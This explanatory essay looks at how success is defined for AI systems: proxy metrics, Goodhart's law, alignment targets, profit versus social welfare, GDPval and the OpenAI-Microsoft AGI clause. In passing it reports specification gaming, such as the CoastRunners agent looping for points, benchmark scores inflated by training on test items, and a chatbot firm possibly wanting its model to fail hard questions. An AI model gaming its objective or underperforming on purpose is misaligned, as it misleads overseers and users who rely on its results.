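# What counts as success for an AI system when its objective is hard to specify, and why profit does not measure social value

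## Objectives, proxies and whose goals count

An artificial intelligence (AI) system usually has an objective function, a quantity that its developers train or tune it to make as large as possible. For a chess program, this can be the share of games it wins, which is nearly the same as the aim itself. Many everyday systems serve aims that are harder to specify, such as keeping people informed, matching applicants to jobs or improving health. Such an aim is a construct, something people want to know or improve but cannot measure directly. Developers therefore use a proxy, a quantity they can measure, in place of the construct, much as a school uses test scores in place of learning. This raises the questions of how closely the proxy tracks the construct and whose aims the construct ought to reflect.

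### One feed at four levels

A social media feed can succeed or fail at several levels. *Setting and Measuring Goals*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on building products with machine learning, separates the goals of the model, the product, its users and the organisation behind it, and adds the people the product affects indirectly. For a feed, similar levels are the training objective (predicted clicks), a product metric (daily use), the company's goal (revenue) and social value.

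At the lowest level, developers train a model on records of which posts users clicked and which they scrolled past. The model estimates the probability that a given user will click a given post. Training raises its estimates for posts that users clicked and lowers them for posts they scrolled past. The feed then shows the posts with the highest estimates first. Success at this level means predicting clicks accurately, which developers can check on records they kept out of the training data.

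The product team tracks a different number, perhaps how many people open the app each day. Clicks and daily visits are both forms of engagement, the general term for observed use of a product, as are replies and watch time. But one form of engagement can rise while another falls. Suppose 12 of every 100 users who see a headline promising a celebrity scandal click on it, while 5 of every 100 click on a friend's holiday photograph. A model that predicts both figures perfectly ranks the scandal first. If most of the 12 close the page within seconds, and some of them come to find the app tiresome and open it less often, daily visits fall even though the model predicted clicks perfectly. *Setting and Measuring Goals* mentions a similar gap at a hotel booking service, where better models did not lead to more bookings in many experiments.

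Daily use is in turn only a proxy for revenue. Managers watch it because they can measure it now and expect later profit to rise and fall with it, but a feed can gain users who see few ads or whom few advertisers want to reach. The textbook chapter describes a sharper conflict at an invented company that sells a legal chatbot to law firms, which hope it will bring them clients. A more capable model answers more questions without a lawyer, so the people asking are happier but fewer of them go to the firms. A mediocre model may therefore be good enough for the company, which may even intend it to fail on hard questions.

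Social value is the effect of a system on everyone it touches, including effects that no one pays for, and people disagree about how to weigh those effects against each other. A platform's revenue can grow while its users sleep badly, or while a rumour that spread there harms people who have never opened an account. These harms may not show up in the accuracy of the platform's click model, its daily user count or its financial statements.

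What users want is harder to identify, because their revealed preferences, inferred from their choices, can differ from their stated preferences, which are what they say they want. A user might click on every story about a celebrity quarrel but tell a survey that she wants to see fewer of them, and a feed trained on clicks would miss her survey answer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes heavy reliance on human preferences, including those suggested by clicks, as existing practice in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the right goals. It also reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shaped by what a person has got used to). Researchers have run experiments on feeds to find out how often what users click on differs from what benefits them.

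### Goodhart's law

A proxy may track its construct well until somebody makes it a target, after which it tends to lose its value as a measure. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. The authorities had adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984, reprinted from a 1975 article) called the experience of operating it "troublesome and at times unhappy". Goodhart's original wording, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), was that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised this into the familiar saying about measures and targets.

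The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that his version arguably came first. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is meant to monitor.

School testing is a familiar example. In about 1970, schools in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, hired private contractors to give extra lessons to pupils who had fallen behind, and agreed to pay the contractors according to the pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator uncovered this, the contractors pointed out in their defence that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test. The test might have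 been a fair sign of what the children knew under ordinary teaching, but it no longer was, and the lessons had also got worse.

A click-driven feed can suffer both kinds of damage. Clicks become a poorer sign of interest once publishers learn which headlines attract them, and publishers who write for the ranking also change what there is to read. AI benchmarks have the same problem. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with the ability it is meant to measure. That correlation weakens when developers train on public data containing the test items, report results selectively, or tune a model to the tastes of the people who rate it.

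Goodhart's law describes a tendency that does not hold everywhere. Suppose the measure is the true goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + D, and we choose the option with the highest M out of a very large number. If discrepancies are distributed like human height, with very few extreme values, the chosen option's M is probably high partly because its G is high, so choosing it helps. If they are distributed like wealth, with a few enormous values, the chosen option is likely to have an enormous D and an unremarkable G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on this tail of the distribution. They call the law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm.

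That work assumed that goal and discrepancy are statistically independent, but in a feed they may well not be. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) relax this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect as long as extreme values of both quantities are rare, but they also construct a case with a long-tailed discrepancy in which over-optimisation occurs. For a feed, the practical question is whether a few posts draw clicks far out of proportion to their value to readers, which only data about actual posts can answer.

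### Direct and social alignment

Even a perfect proxy would not settle whose goal the AI system should pursue. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) treat using an AI system as delegation, in which a principal, the party that wants something done, hands a task to an agent. Economists who study delegation usually start with a human agent who already has goals, such as avoiding hard work, and ask how pay and penalties can steer that person. The maker of an AI system has to give it goals. This takes three steps, and each can go wrong.

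The principal must first identify the goal. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a developer builds a feed to maximise engagement and finds that it also increases political polarisation. His goal was too narrow because it left out something he cared about. The principal must then communicate the goal accurately to the system. A man tells his phone to "call Jon", and it calls his boss instead of his brother, who is listed in his contacts as Jonathan.

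The last step is to turn the goal into action. This step can fail in a program that screens résumés, for example. Its developer wants it to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The program still finds correlates of race, such as names, addresses and schools, and reproduces the bias in past hiring. Korinek and Balwit classify this as a failure of implementation, but they concede that the steps are not clearly separate, and one could as easily classify it as a failure to convey the goal.

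In each of these stories, the operator does not get what he wanted. Korinek and Balwit call this a failure of direct alignment, which they define as a system's pursuit of goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the effect on other people. Social alignment is the pursuit of goals consistent with those of society, counting everyone the system affects. They illustrate a failure of social alignment with the same polarising feed, except that the developer now learns about the polarisation and carries on. The software could be identical in both versions. A better specification would help the developer who is dismayed by the polarisation, because his problem is technical. If the developer is indifferent, he already has the system he wants, and better engineering in his service does nothing for the public. Any correction then has to come from outside, through social norms, law or taxes. Both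 versions assume that the feed polarises people; whether real feeds do is a separate question.

In this scheme, predicted clicks, daily use and revenue all measure whether the feed serves its operator. Social value also includes the effects on everyone else, including externalities, which are the harms and benefits to people outside a transaction.

Members of a society disagree about much, so for social alignment Korinek and Balwit require only that an AI system not contradict the rankings on which there is general agreement, for instance that saving lives is good and that discrimination against minorities is bad. A company whose AI system takes customers from a rival harms the rival, but the system can still count as socially aligned because society accepts lawful competition that benefits consumers. The definition doesn't determine what a system should do where there is no agreement. This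 limits its use for a feed, since people disagree about how much gossip, argument or news a good feed contains.

### What a system could align with

Aligning a system with a person's goals also requires choosing what counts as a goal, because the person's orders, intentions, habits and interests can conflict. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things a system could align with, focusing mainly on the simple case of one person and one system. The right-hand column below applies his list to the feed.

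| Target | What the system does | What a feed would show |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Posts from the accounts she picked, in the order she set |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Posts that serve the purpose behind her settings, such as keeping up with family |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Posts like the ones she has clicked |
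| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Posts she would pick if she knew beforehand what was in them |
| Interest or well-being | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Posts that do her good, whether or not she would click |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Posts that also take account of people other than her |

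Gabriel finds fault with each entry on the list in turn. A system that follows instructions can take them too literally. King Midas got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and an AI agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A system that understood what people intend would avoid such mistakes, but people can intend foolish or harmful things.

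Behaviour appeals to developers of feeds partly because it provides plenty of data. But many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, so inferring preferences from it requires contestable assumptions about how rational people are. Developers also learn little from behaviour about what people want in rare situations such as emergencies. Even correctly inferred preferences may be a poor guide, because people can want things that hurt them or want to control how others live, and people living in deprivation can scale down their wishes to fit it.

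Correcting preferences for ignorance and bad reasoning removes some of these errors. But developers must then decide what counts as a correction instead of just observing what people want, and a well-informed person can still want to do harm. Interests seem a firmer basis to Gabriel, because most people accept core elements of well-being such as health, security, education and social relationships. However, theft may be in someone's interest without being permissible, and a list of interests does not determine whose should give way when they conflict. Values can cover such conflicts, as well as animals, future people and the natural world, but the hardest question is still which values to use and who has the right to choose them.

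The technical method does not determine which target to choose. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) observes that AI researchers often confuse the six targets, and that a reward function, the numerical signal from which a system learns, could accommodate any of them with minor modifications. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) says that alignment research has tended to focus on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single operator.

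The wider literature has not settled on the vocabulary either. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment varied and were often shallow, and that some papers gave none. Their search covered computer science papers in English up to November 2023 and excluded work on governance, so it may miss more careful usage elsewhere. Within computer science, though, a claim that a system is "aligned" means little unless its makers specify what and whom it is aligned with.

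### Five positions

Writers take five broad positions on what success should mean for an AI system. Some accept market value as the measure, arguing that people pay for what benefits them. Others want a better metric, one that its users have tested against the construct it stands for. Some computer scientists doubt that anyone can write down the right objective. They propose systems that treat their objective as uncertain and keep learning about it from people, and they cite, among other things, a theorem about objectives that omit something people care about. Others start from disagreement about values and hold that a system succeeds when its goals come from a procedure that the people it affects can accept as fair. Some philosophers deny that the goods at stake can all be measured on a single scale, so they think part of the work requires judgement that no objective function can replace.

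## The case for market value as the measure of success

Some economists and business writers argue that an AI system succeeds if it adds to the market value of the company that runs it, which companies already try to increase. Market value is what investors would pay for the company given the profits they expect. Because it depends on future profits as well as this quarter's revenue, a company whose feed makes money now by driving users away loses value as soon as investors notice. A defender of this view need only think that profit is a better proxy for benefit than the alternatives, not that it is good in itself.

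### From price to value

The argument starts from willingness to pay, the most money a person would give for something. Suppose an exporter would pay at most $100 to have a contract translated. An AI company charges her $80 and spends $50 on computing power, electricity and staff time. She would not knowingly pay $80 for something worth less to her, so the sale is evidence that the translation is worth at least that much. The company had to outbid other firms that wanted the same chips and staff, so the $50 roughly reflects what those resources would have been worth elsewhere. The $30 profit therefore suggests that the company turned resources worth $50 into something worth at least $80. The total gain is larger, because the exporter also keeps $20 of consumer surplus, the difference between what the translation is worth to her and what she paid.

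This reasoning depends on three conditions. The first is competition. If the exporter has nowhere else to go, the company can charge her $95, and its profit rises by $15 although the translation is no better. The second is that buyers know what they are getting. If the system has mistranslated a penalty clause and the exporter cannot read Spanish, her payment reflects only what she believed she was buying. The third is that there are no externalities. If the power station behind the data centre pollutes a nearby town, neither the $80 nor the $50 includes the harm to the townspeople. Where all three conditions hold, a company can raise its profit only by making something that buyers value more or by using fewer resources to make it.

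Using market value also means that nobody has to define success in advance. Gabriel's list of things a system could align with does not settle who should choose among them. In a market, each buyer applies her own standard and spends money she could have used for something else, whereas answering a survey costs her nothing.

### Friedman on the manager's duty

The economist Milton Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that corporate executives work for a company's owners and so should run it as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". But if the owners founded a hospital or a school to provide a service, he wrote, the manager's duty is to provide it.

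According to the article's headline, the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. Elrick and Thies point out that this exact wording appears nowhere else in Friedman's writings. His full statement, from his earlier book *Capitalism and Freedom*, requires a business to stay within the rules of the game, meaning open and free competition without deception or fraud. Those rules require competition and partly ensure that buyers are informed. He treated externalities such as pollution mainly as a matter for government.

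Friedman considered an executive who holds down prices to fight inflation, spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interest requires, or hires long-term unemployed people over better-qualified applicants. In each case, Friedman argued, the executive is spending other people's money, which comes from shareholders if returns fall, customers if prices rise and employees if wages drop. In effect he is imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, without the elections and checks that constrain a government. He probably also lacks the knowledge to spend it well, because running a company does not teach anyone whether holding down one price reduces inflation or just moves the spending elsewhere.

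The same objection applies to an AI company that gives up revenue to show people what its managers consider better news. By Friedman's reasoning, nobody authorized those managers to decide which news is better. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, Friedman wants managers to pursue direct alignment with the owners and leaves social alignment mostly to law and custom.

Friedman anticipated the objection that politics is too slow for urgent problems. He answered that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and now want to get their way by undemocratic means. His answer draws on his view that in an ideal market nothing happens without everyone's agreement, because people take part only in exchanges that benefit them, while in politics the outvoted have to conform. He accepted that some matters need politics but wanted to keep their number small.

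His answer is strongest when voters have considered a problem and declined to act. It is weaker for a new technology, because the lack of a law on something like how a feed ranks posts may only mean that legislators have not yet considered it.

### A single score to answer for

Friedman admitted that it can be hard to judge how well a manager is doing, but he thought the criterion was straightforward. Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, And The Corporate Objective Function*, developed this point into an argument about accountability. He opposed stakeholder theory, the view that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the company, including employees, customers and neighbours. Jensen objected that a manager told to maximise several things has no principled way to choose between them when they conflict, and nobody can hold him to account for the choice.

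A manager might have to increase both a feed's revenue and its users' satisfaction. One design would add $2 million a year but lower average satisfaction from 7.0 to 6.8 out of 10. Another would leave revenue unchanged and raise satisfaction to 7.1. He can defend either design to his superiors by pointing to the number it improves. To choose on principle, he needs to know how many dollars a tenth of a point of satisfaction is worth, and setting that rate combines the two goals into a single objective.

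Jensen had the same complaint about the Balanced Scorecard, a management tool that reports financial results alongside measures such as customer satisfaction. He thought it could help managers understand what drives shareholder value, but he opposed using it to assess performance or set pay because it gives no single score that separates good work from poor. AI developers face a similar problem when they train a model on several signals, such as clicks, complaints and survey answers, and must decide how to weight them.

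The argument supports having a single score, but that score need not be market value. It could be a weighted sum of revenue and satisfaction. The advantage of market value is that outsiders set it by buying and selling shares with their own money, whereas managers who designed their own index could change the weights after a bad year. An independent body could fix the weights instead, though it would then have to justify them. Having a single score does not prevent gaming either, since the contractors in Texarkana had one and still taught the answers to the test.

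### Shareholders who want more than money

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept Friedman's premise that managers of many public companies should serve the shareholders, but dispute his account of what shareholders want. Most shares ultimately belong to ordinary people, some of whom buy electric cars or fair trade coffee at some cost to themselves. They ask why such a person, if she would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution, would not want a company she partly owns to do the same.

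Friedman's followers can answer that the company should earn the money and let each shareholder spend her share on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree about charity, since a shareholder can donate her dividend as easily as the company could. But they argue that the answer fails when the profit and the harm come from the same activity and shareholders cannot easily undo the harm. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders could put the profits towards gun control, but it might be more efficient for Walmart not to sell the magazines. A social media feed may be a similar case. If the ranking that earns the money also polarises people, a shareholder has no obvious way to reverse the effect with her dividend.

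Their model makes the difference from market value exact. A company can make $100 in profit and do no harm, or make $150 and cause $60 of pollution. Subtracting the harm leaves society with $100 from the clean option and $90 from the dirty one, but market value favours the dirty one. Now let λ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a shareholder gives to harm suffered by others. She votes for the clean option if

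100 > 150 − 60λ,

that is, if λ is greater than 5/6. In general, λ has to exceed the profit given up divided by the harm avoided. If shareholders vote, the clean option wins when the median shareholder passes this threshold.

Without a vote, a takeover can produce the dirty option even if most shareholders oppose it. Investors who expect the company to stay clean value it at $100. A bidder offers $120 and announces that, once he has a majority, he will force out the remaining shareholders at a price equivalent to $110. Each small shareholder knows her decision will almost certainly not change the outcome. If the bid succeeds, she is better off having sold at $120 than being forced out at $110, and if it fails, she can buy her shares back for less than she received. So everyone sells, including people who would have voted against the bid, and the bidder switches to the dirty option and earns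 $150. A well-meaning bidder can't profit in the same way from cleaning up a dirty company, because he would pay $150 for it and earn only $100. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift".

They acknowledge that court rulings and takeover defences have made such bids difficult in the United States. But they think some drift may remain because directors and fund managers mistakenly believe they have a legal duty to maximise market value. They propose letting shareholders vote on the broad outlines of company policy, or having directors poll them. Investors who do not want to study every question could choose a fund that promises to vote a certain way, for example against selling assault weapons to the public. In a later paper, *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), Hart and Zingales report a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, including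 some demands that may reduce market value. Such demands are hard to explain if shareholders care only about money.

The proposal gives up part of what Jensen valued. Hart and Zingales call shareholder welfare "a very slippery concept to define and measure", and they consider it a legitimate worry that managers could pass off self-interest as ethics. They also say they cannot rule out that market value is the best workable objective if shareholders' social preferences differ enough. The proposal also leaves people who own no shares dependent on the consciences of those who do. Even if λ were 0.8 for every shareholder, which is high, shareholders in the example above would vote for the dirty option, leaving society $10 worse off.

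### Judging models by money

Practical advice on machine learning applies the market view to individual models. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Leaders Should Know About Measuring AI Project Value*, Eric Siegel tells managers to judge models by revenue, profit and savings instead of technical measures such as accuracy. He cites a 2023 survey in which data scientists ranked business measures the most important but said technical ones were the most commonly used.

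Siegel's main example is a bank whose customers make 100 million card payments a year, of which 100,000 are fraudulent. Each missed fraud costs the bank $500, so without any detection it loses $50 million. A model that treats every payment as legitimate is right 99.9% of the time but saves nothing. Siegel describes another model that is only 99.8% accurate but saves $16 million. If that accuracy figure is exact, the model makes 200,000 errors. Since each wrongly blocked payment costs $100, the saving implies 35,000 missed frauds and 165,000 wrongly blocked payments, which together cost $34 million. Accuracy doesn't reflect the saving because it counts a missed fraud and a wrongly blocked payment equally.

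The $100 for a wrongly blocked payment is an estimate of what the bank loses when an annoyed customer starts using another card, not of the trouble caused to her. The two amounts might be close if she could easily switch banks, but if every bank blocked payments as often, her annoyance would cost this one very little. So Siegel's arithmetic includes customers' interests only as far as competition makes the bank pay for neglecting them.

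AI companies also use economic value to decide what to test. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built at OpenAI. The researchers started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Among occupations done mostly on computers, they picked the 44 with the highest total pay, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal document or a spreadsheet. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, and its dollar value is the estimated completion time multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage.

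Experts in the occupation score a model by comparing its work with a human professional's, without being told which is which. In the 2025 results, which cover a public subset of 220 tasks, the graders rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* lists 38.8% for OpenAI's own GPT-5 and 12.4% for its older GPT-4o. *GDPval*, a 2026 poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, gives roughly 74% for the best model by then.

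Other organisations have adopted the tasks. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs models on the public subset with access to a web browser and a command line, and its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* converts blind comparisons into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 was first with 1890 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An Elo rating measures a model only relative to the others compared, so it cannot be compared with the 74%.

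GDPval gives better evidence about paid work than an exam-style benchmark does, but it covers only part of that work. Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical tasks, work that depends on talking to other people, and tasks in which the worker first has to find out what the client needs. The benchmark includes registered nurses, for example, but tests only the written and digital side of nursing. Two expert graders agree on only 71% of comparisons. The dollar figure measures the cost of a professional's time, not what the finished work was worth to the client or how it affected anyone else.

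### The AGI clause

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft, tied Microsoft's commercial rights to a definition of success in AI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter set the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

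The two companies therefore needed a way to determine when that had happened, and the Charter's wording was too loose to provide one. It doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, by how much, or how to count "most" work. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit threshold as an addition to the Charter's definition, so the systems would have had to meet both tests. OpenAI was then losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

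The reported terms do not support reading the $100 billion figure as OpenAI's real view of what AI is for. The figure was the most that the early investors could receive, so it marked the point at which OpenAI's systems could pay them in full, a natural time for an investor's special rights to end. OpenAI's Charter treats reaching AGI and making it benefit humanity as separate matters, and nothing in the reported terms equates profit with that benefit. Profit was useful to the two companies because accountants can measure it, but the reported test concerned the ability to generate profits, which the companies could still dispute.

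Their next test relied on expert judgement. Nolan (2025) reports in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried it would do so too early. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed profit threshold, unless OpenAI also judged whether its systems could earn the money. OpenAI (2025) announced that under the new agreement, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep making revenue-share payments to Microsoft until the panel had verified one. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first, but it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even if they counted as AGI.

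The panel's role in the payments lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for establishing it had not changed. On 27 April they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the technology site The Verge both read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. Both companies can check the date, percentage and cap without agreeing on what AGI is.

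## Where profit and social value come apart

A company's profit is one part of what its product does for people. Social value, W, includes the rest:

W = profit + consumer surplus + net effect on third parties.

In the translation example, profit was $30 and consumer surplus $20. If the power station does $5 of harm to its neighbours, W is 30 + 20 − 5 = $45. At the higher price of $95, profit is $45 and consumer surplus $5, so W is still 45 + 5 − 5 = $45. A price divides the gain between buyer and seller, and changes the total only if it puts some buyers off.

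Korinek and Balwit describe a benchmark they call ideal social alignment, based on welfare economics, the study of how well off people are under different outcomes. They concede that nobody can attain it in practice. W is a crude version of such a benchmark because it adds up dollars and weights each one equally, no matter who gains or loses it.

Suppose a company can run one of two feeds, with these invented results in millions of dollars a year:

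| | Profit | Consumer surplus | Effect on third parties | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 10 | 4 | −8 | 6 |
| Feed B | 8 | 7 | −2 | 13 |

A company that maximises profit runs feed A because it earns 2 more than feed B. Feed B would leave users 3 better off and outsiders 6 better off, so choosing A leaves society 7 worse off, even after counting the company's extra profit.

Profit can be a good guide without equaling W. If W were always five times profit, the company would pick the better feed every time by maximizing profit. Profit misleads when the effects it omits differ between two options by more than the profits do, and in the opposite direction. The equation also has a problem of its own, because economists estimate consumer surplus from what people would pay for a product, or what they would accept to give it up, and those amounts can be a poor measure of how much good the product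 does.

### Benefits that companies do not capture

Companies usually keep only a small part of the value they create. Rivals copy a good idea, competition pushes the price down, and a seller who charges everyone the same price can't collect the most that each buyer would pay. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers.

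Chatbots may be an extreme case, since many people use them for free. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the American consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024 at $97 billion, in a newspaper article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). In slides, Collis calculates this as 82.3 million users times $98 a month times 12 months. The companies' American revenue from these tools was about $7 billion, so by this estimate about 93% of the gains went to consumers. The companies' profit was a smaller share still, because revenue also has to cover computing and staff.

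In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), who cite Nordhaus's result as around 3%, derive such figures from surveys of American users in July 2025 and March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse at each sum traces out a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value per user, which was $124.50 a month in March 2026. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, that makes $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in the first survey. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives $183 billion for July 2026. The latest rise came from new users, as the average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

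These totals depend heavily on a small share of users. Half of users would give up every chatbot for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. At $500 each, that 12% accounts for $60 of the $124.50. The question was hypothetical, so some of them may have exaggerated. Others may really value the tools at more than $500, in which case counting them at $500 makes the total too low. But the conclusion that users gain more than companies earn would hold even if the total were twice the true value. Half of $172 billion is still about six times the $14.2 billion that Brynjolfsson and colleagues give as the companies' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025.

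The question was also about giving up all AI tools at once. Someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini, so the total greatly overstates one company's contribution. The researchers found no significant difference in value between users of different tools, which is consistent with users seeing them as close substitutes. If they do, a company that raises its price loses customers, and most of the benefit stays with users.

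Profit understates the value of improvements a company can't charge for, so a company guided by profit will pass them over. For example, a feed could let people find what they came for in two minutes and leave. If this made users better off by $3 million a year and cost the company $1 million in advertising revenue, W would rise by $2 million, but the company would have no financial reason to make the change.

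### Effects on people outside the transaction

People outside a transaction cannot refuse it or charge for its effects on them, so a company has no financial reason to count these externalities. Some externalities are benefits. For example, a man who learns from a chatbot how a common fraud works may warn his parents, who never use the chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their surplus figures leave out possible effects such as a loss or gain of expertise and changes in the rate of scientific discovery, and it is not obvious whether these would raise or lower the total.

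External effects are also harder to measure than consumer surplus. Researchers can estimate a chatbot's value to a user by offering money to give it up for a month, but they can't do the same for political polarisation because they can't give one citizen a month of less polarised politics. The harm to each person may also be too small to notice, even when the total is large.

People can put a number on some of the harms they suffer, such as the harm of staying off a platform that all their friends use.

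### Products people use because others do

A student may join TikTok because her friends talk about it, even though she would prefer that none of them had it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases through experiments in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A computer would then draw an offer, and a student would be paid that amount to deactivate only if she had asked for less. Asking for more than she needed could not raise her payment, but it could lose her a deal she wanted.

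The researchers asked about three situations:

| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, when the researchers have asked the other participants at her university to leave too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants at her university, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

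The second row is lower than the first because a platform with fewer friends on it is worth less to a user. In the third row, the average user would pay to have everyone leave. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for this.

The answers are consistent. Let u(1) be the value to a student of using TikTok when others use it, and u(0) the value of staying off it when others use it, both compared with a campus without TikTok. The usual measure of consumer surplus is u(1) − u(0). If we take the averages at face value, u(1) is −$24 and u(1) − u(0) is $55, so u(0) is −$79. The average user loses $24 from TikTok's presence on campus, but she would lose $79 if she alone stayed off it. She is right to keep her account, even though she would be better off if everyone lost theirs. Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap. The usual measure counts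 the $55 she avoids losing as a benefit.

Among the students who did not use TikTok, 83% would have paid for everyone to leave it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the experiment, reports that including these students raises the average payment from $24 to $43. If that is a plain average over the sample of 371 users and 336 non-users, the non-users would have paid about $64 each. TikTok harms these students even though they have no account with the company and don't appear in its user figures.

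To check whether the students simply disliked technology companies, or friends who stare at their phones, the researchers also ran the experiment on map apps. The average student wanted a substantial payment in exchange for everyone losing access to them. Among users who wished a platform did not exist, the most common reason for staying on it was fear of missing out, which 76% gave for Instagram and 40% for TikTok.

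The study has several weaknesses. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who declined probably like the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 57% of those willing to take part said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who were unwilling. The Instagram sample included only 25 non-users. Students also had reason to doubt that a campus-wide deactivation would happen, since two-thirds of a university's students had to sign up. On average, they estimated a 45% chance for Instagram, although those who thought it more likely gave answers less favorable to the platform.

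Only 33% of TikTok users told the researchers they would prefer a world without the app, though 60% would pay for a four-week campus-wide break from it. Some may want a break without wanting the app to disappear for good. The experiment is therefore better evidence that many students would welcome a collective break than that they want TikTok abolished.

A company can profit from this kind of trap by making it more unpleasant to stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, making it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone. This may sell phones without making them better. In the TikTok figures, a feature that lowered u(0) from −$79 to −$90 would raise the measured consumer surplus from $55 to $66, even though users would gain nothing and non-users would lose $11 each.

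### Choices people regret

People can also use a product more than they think they should. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which a person consumes more than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they tested for both in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

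To test for habits, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still spent 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less. People responding only to the money would have returned to their old level as soon as the payments stopped.

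To detect self-control problems, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits that in most cases they could not immediately override. Though no one paid them to, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, and they were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

It is hard to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, because their actions can reveal preferences that conflict. For example, a woman may scroll on her phone past midnight and also pay for an app to stop her. A company that sells advertising earns money from the scrolling, so its revenue reflects only her preference to scroll.

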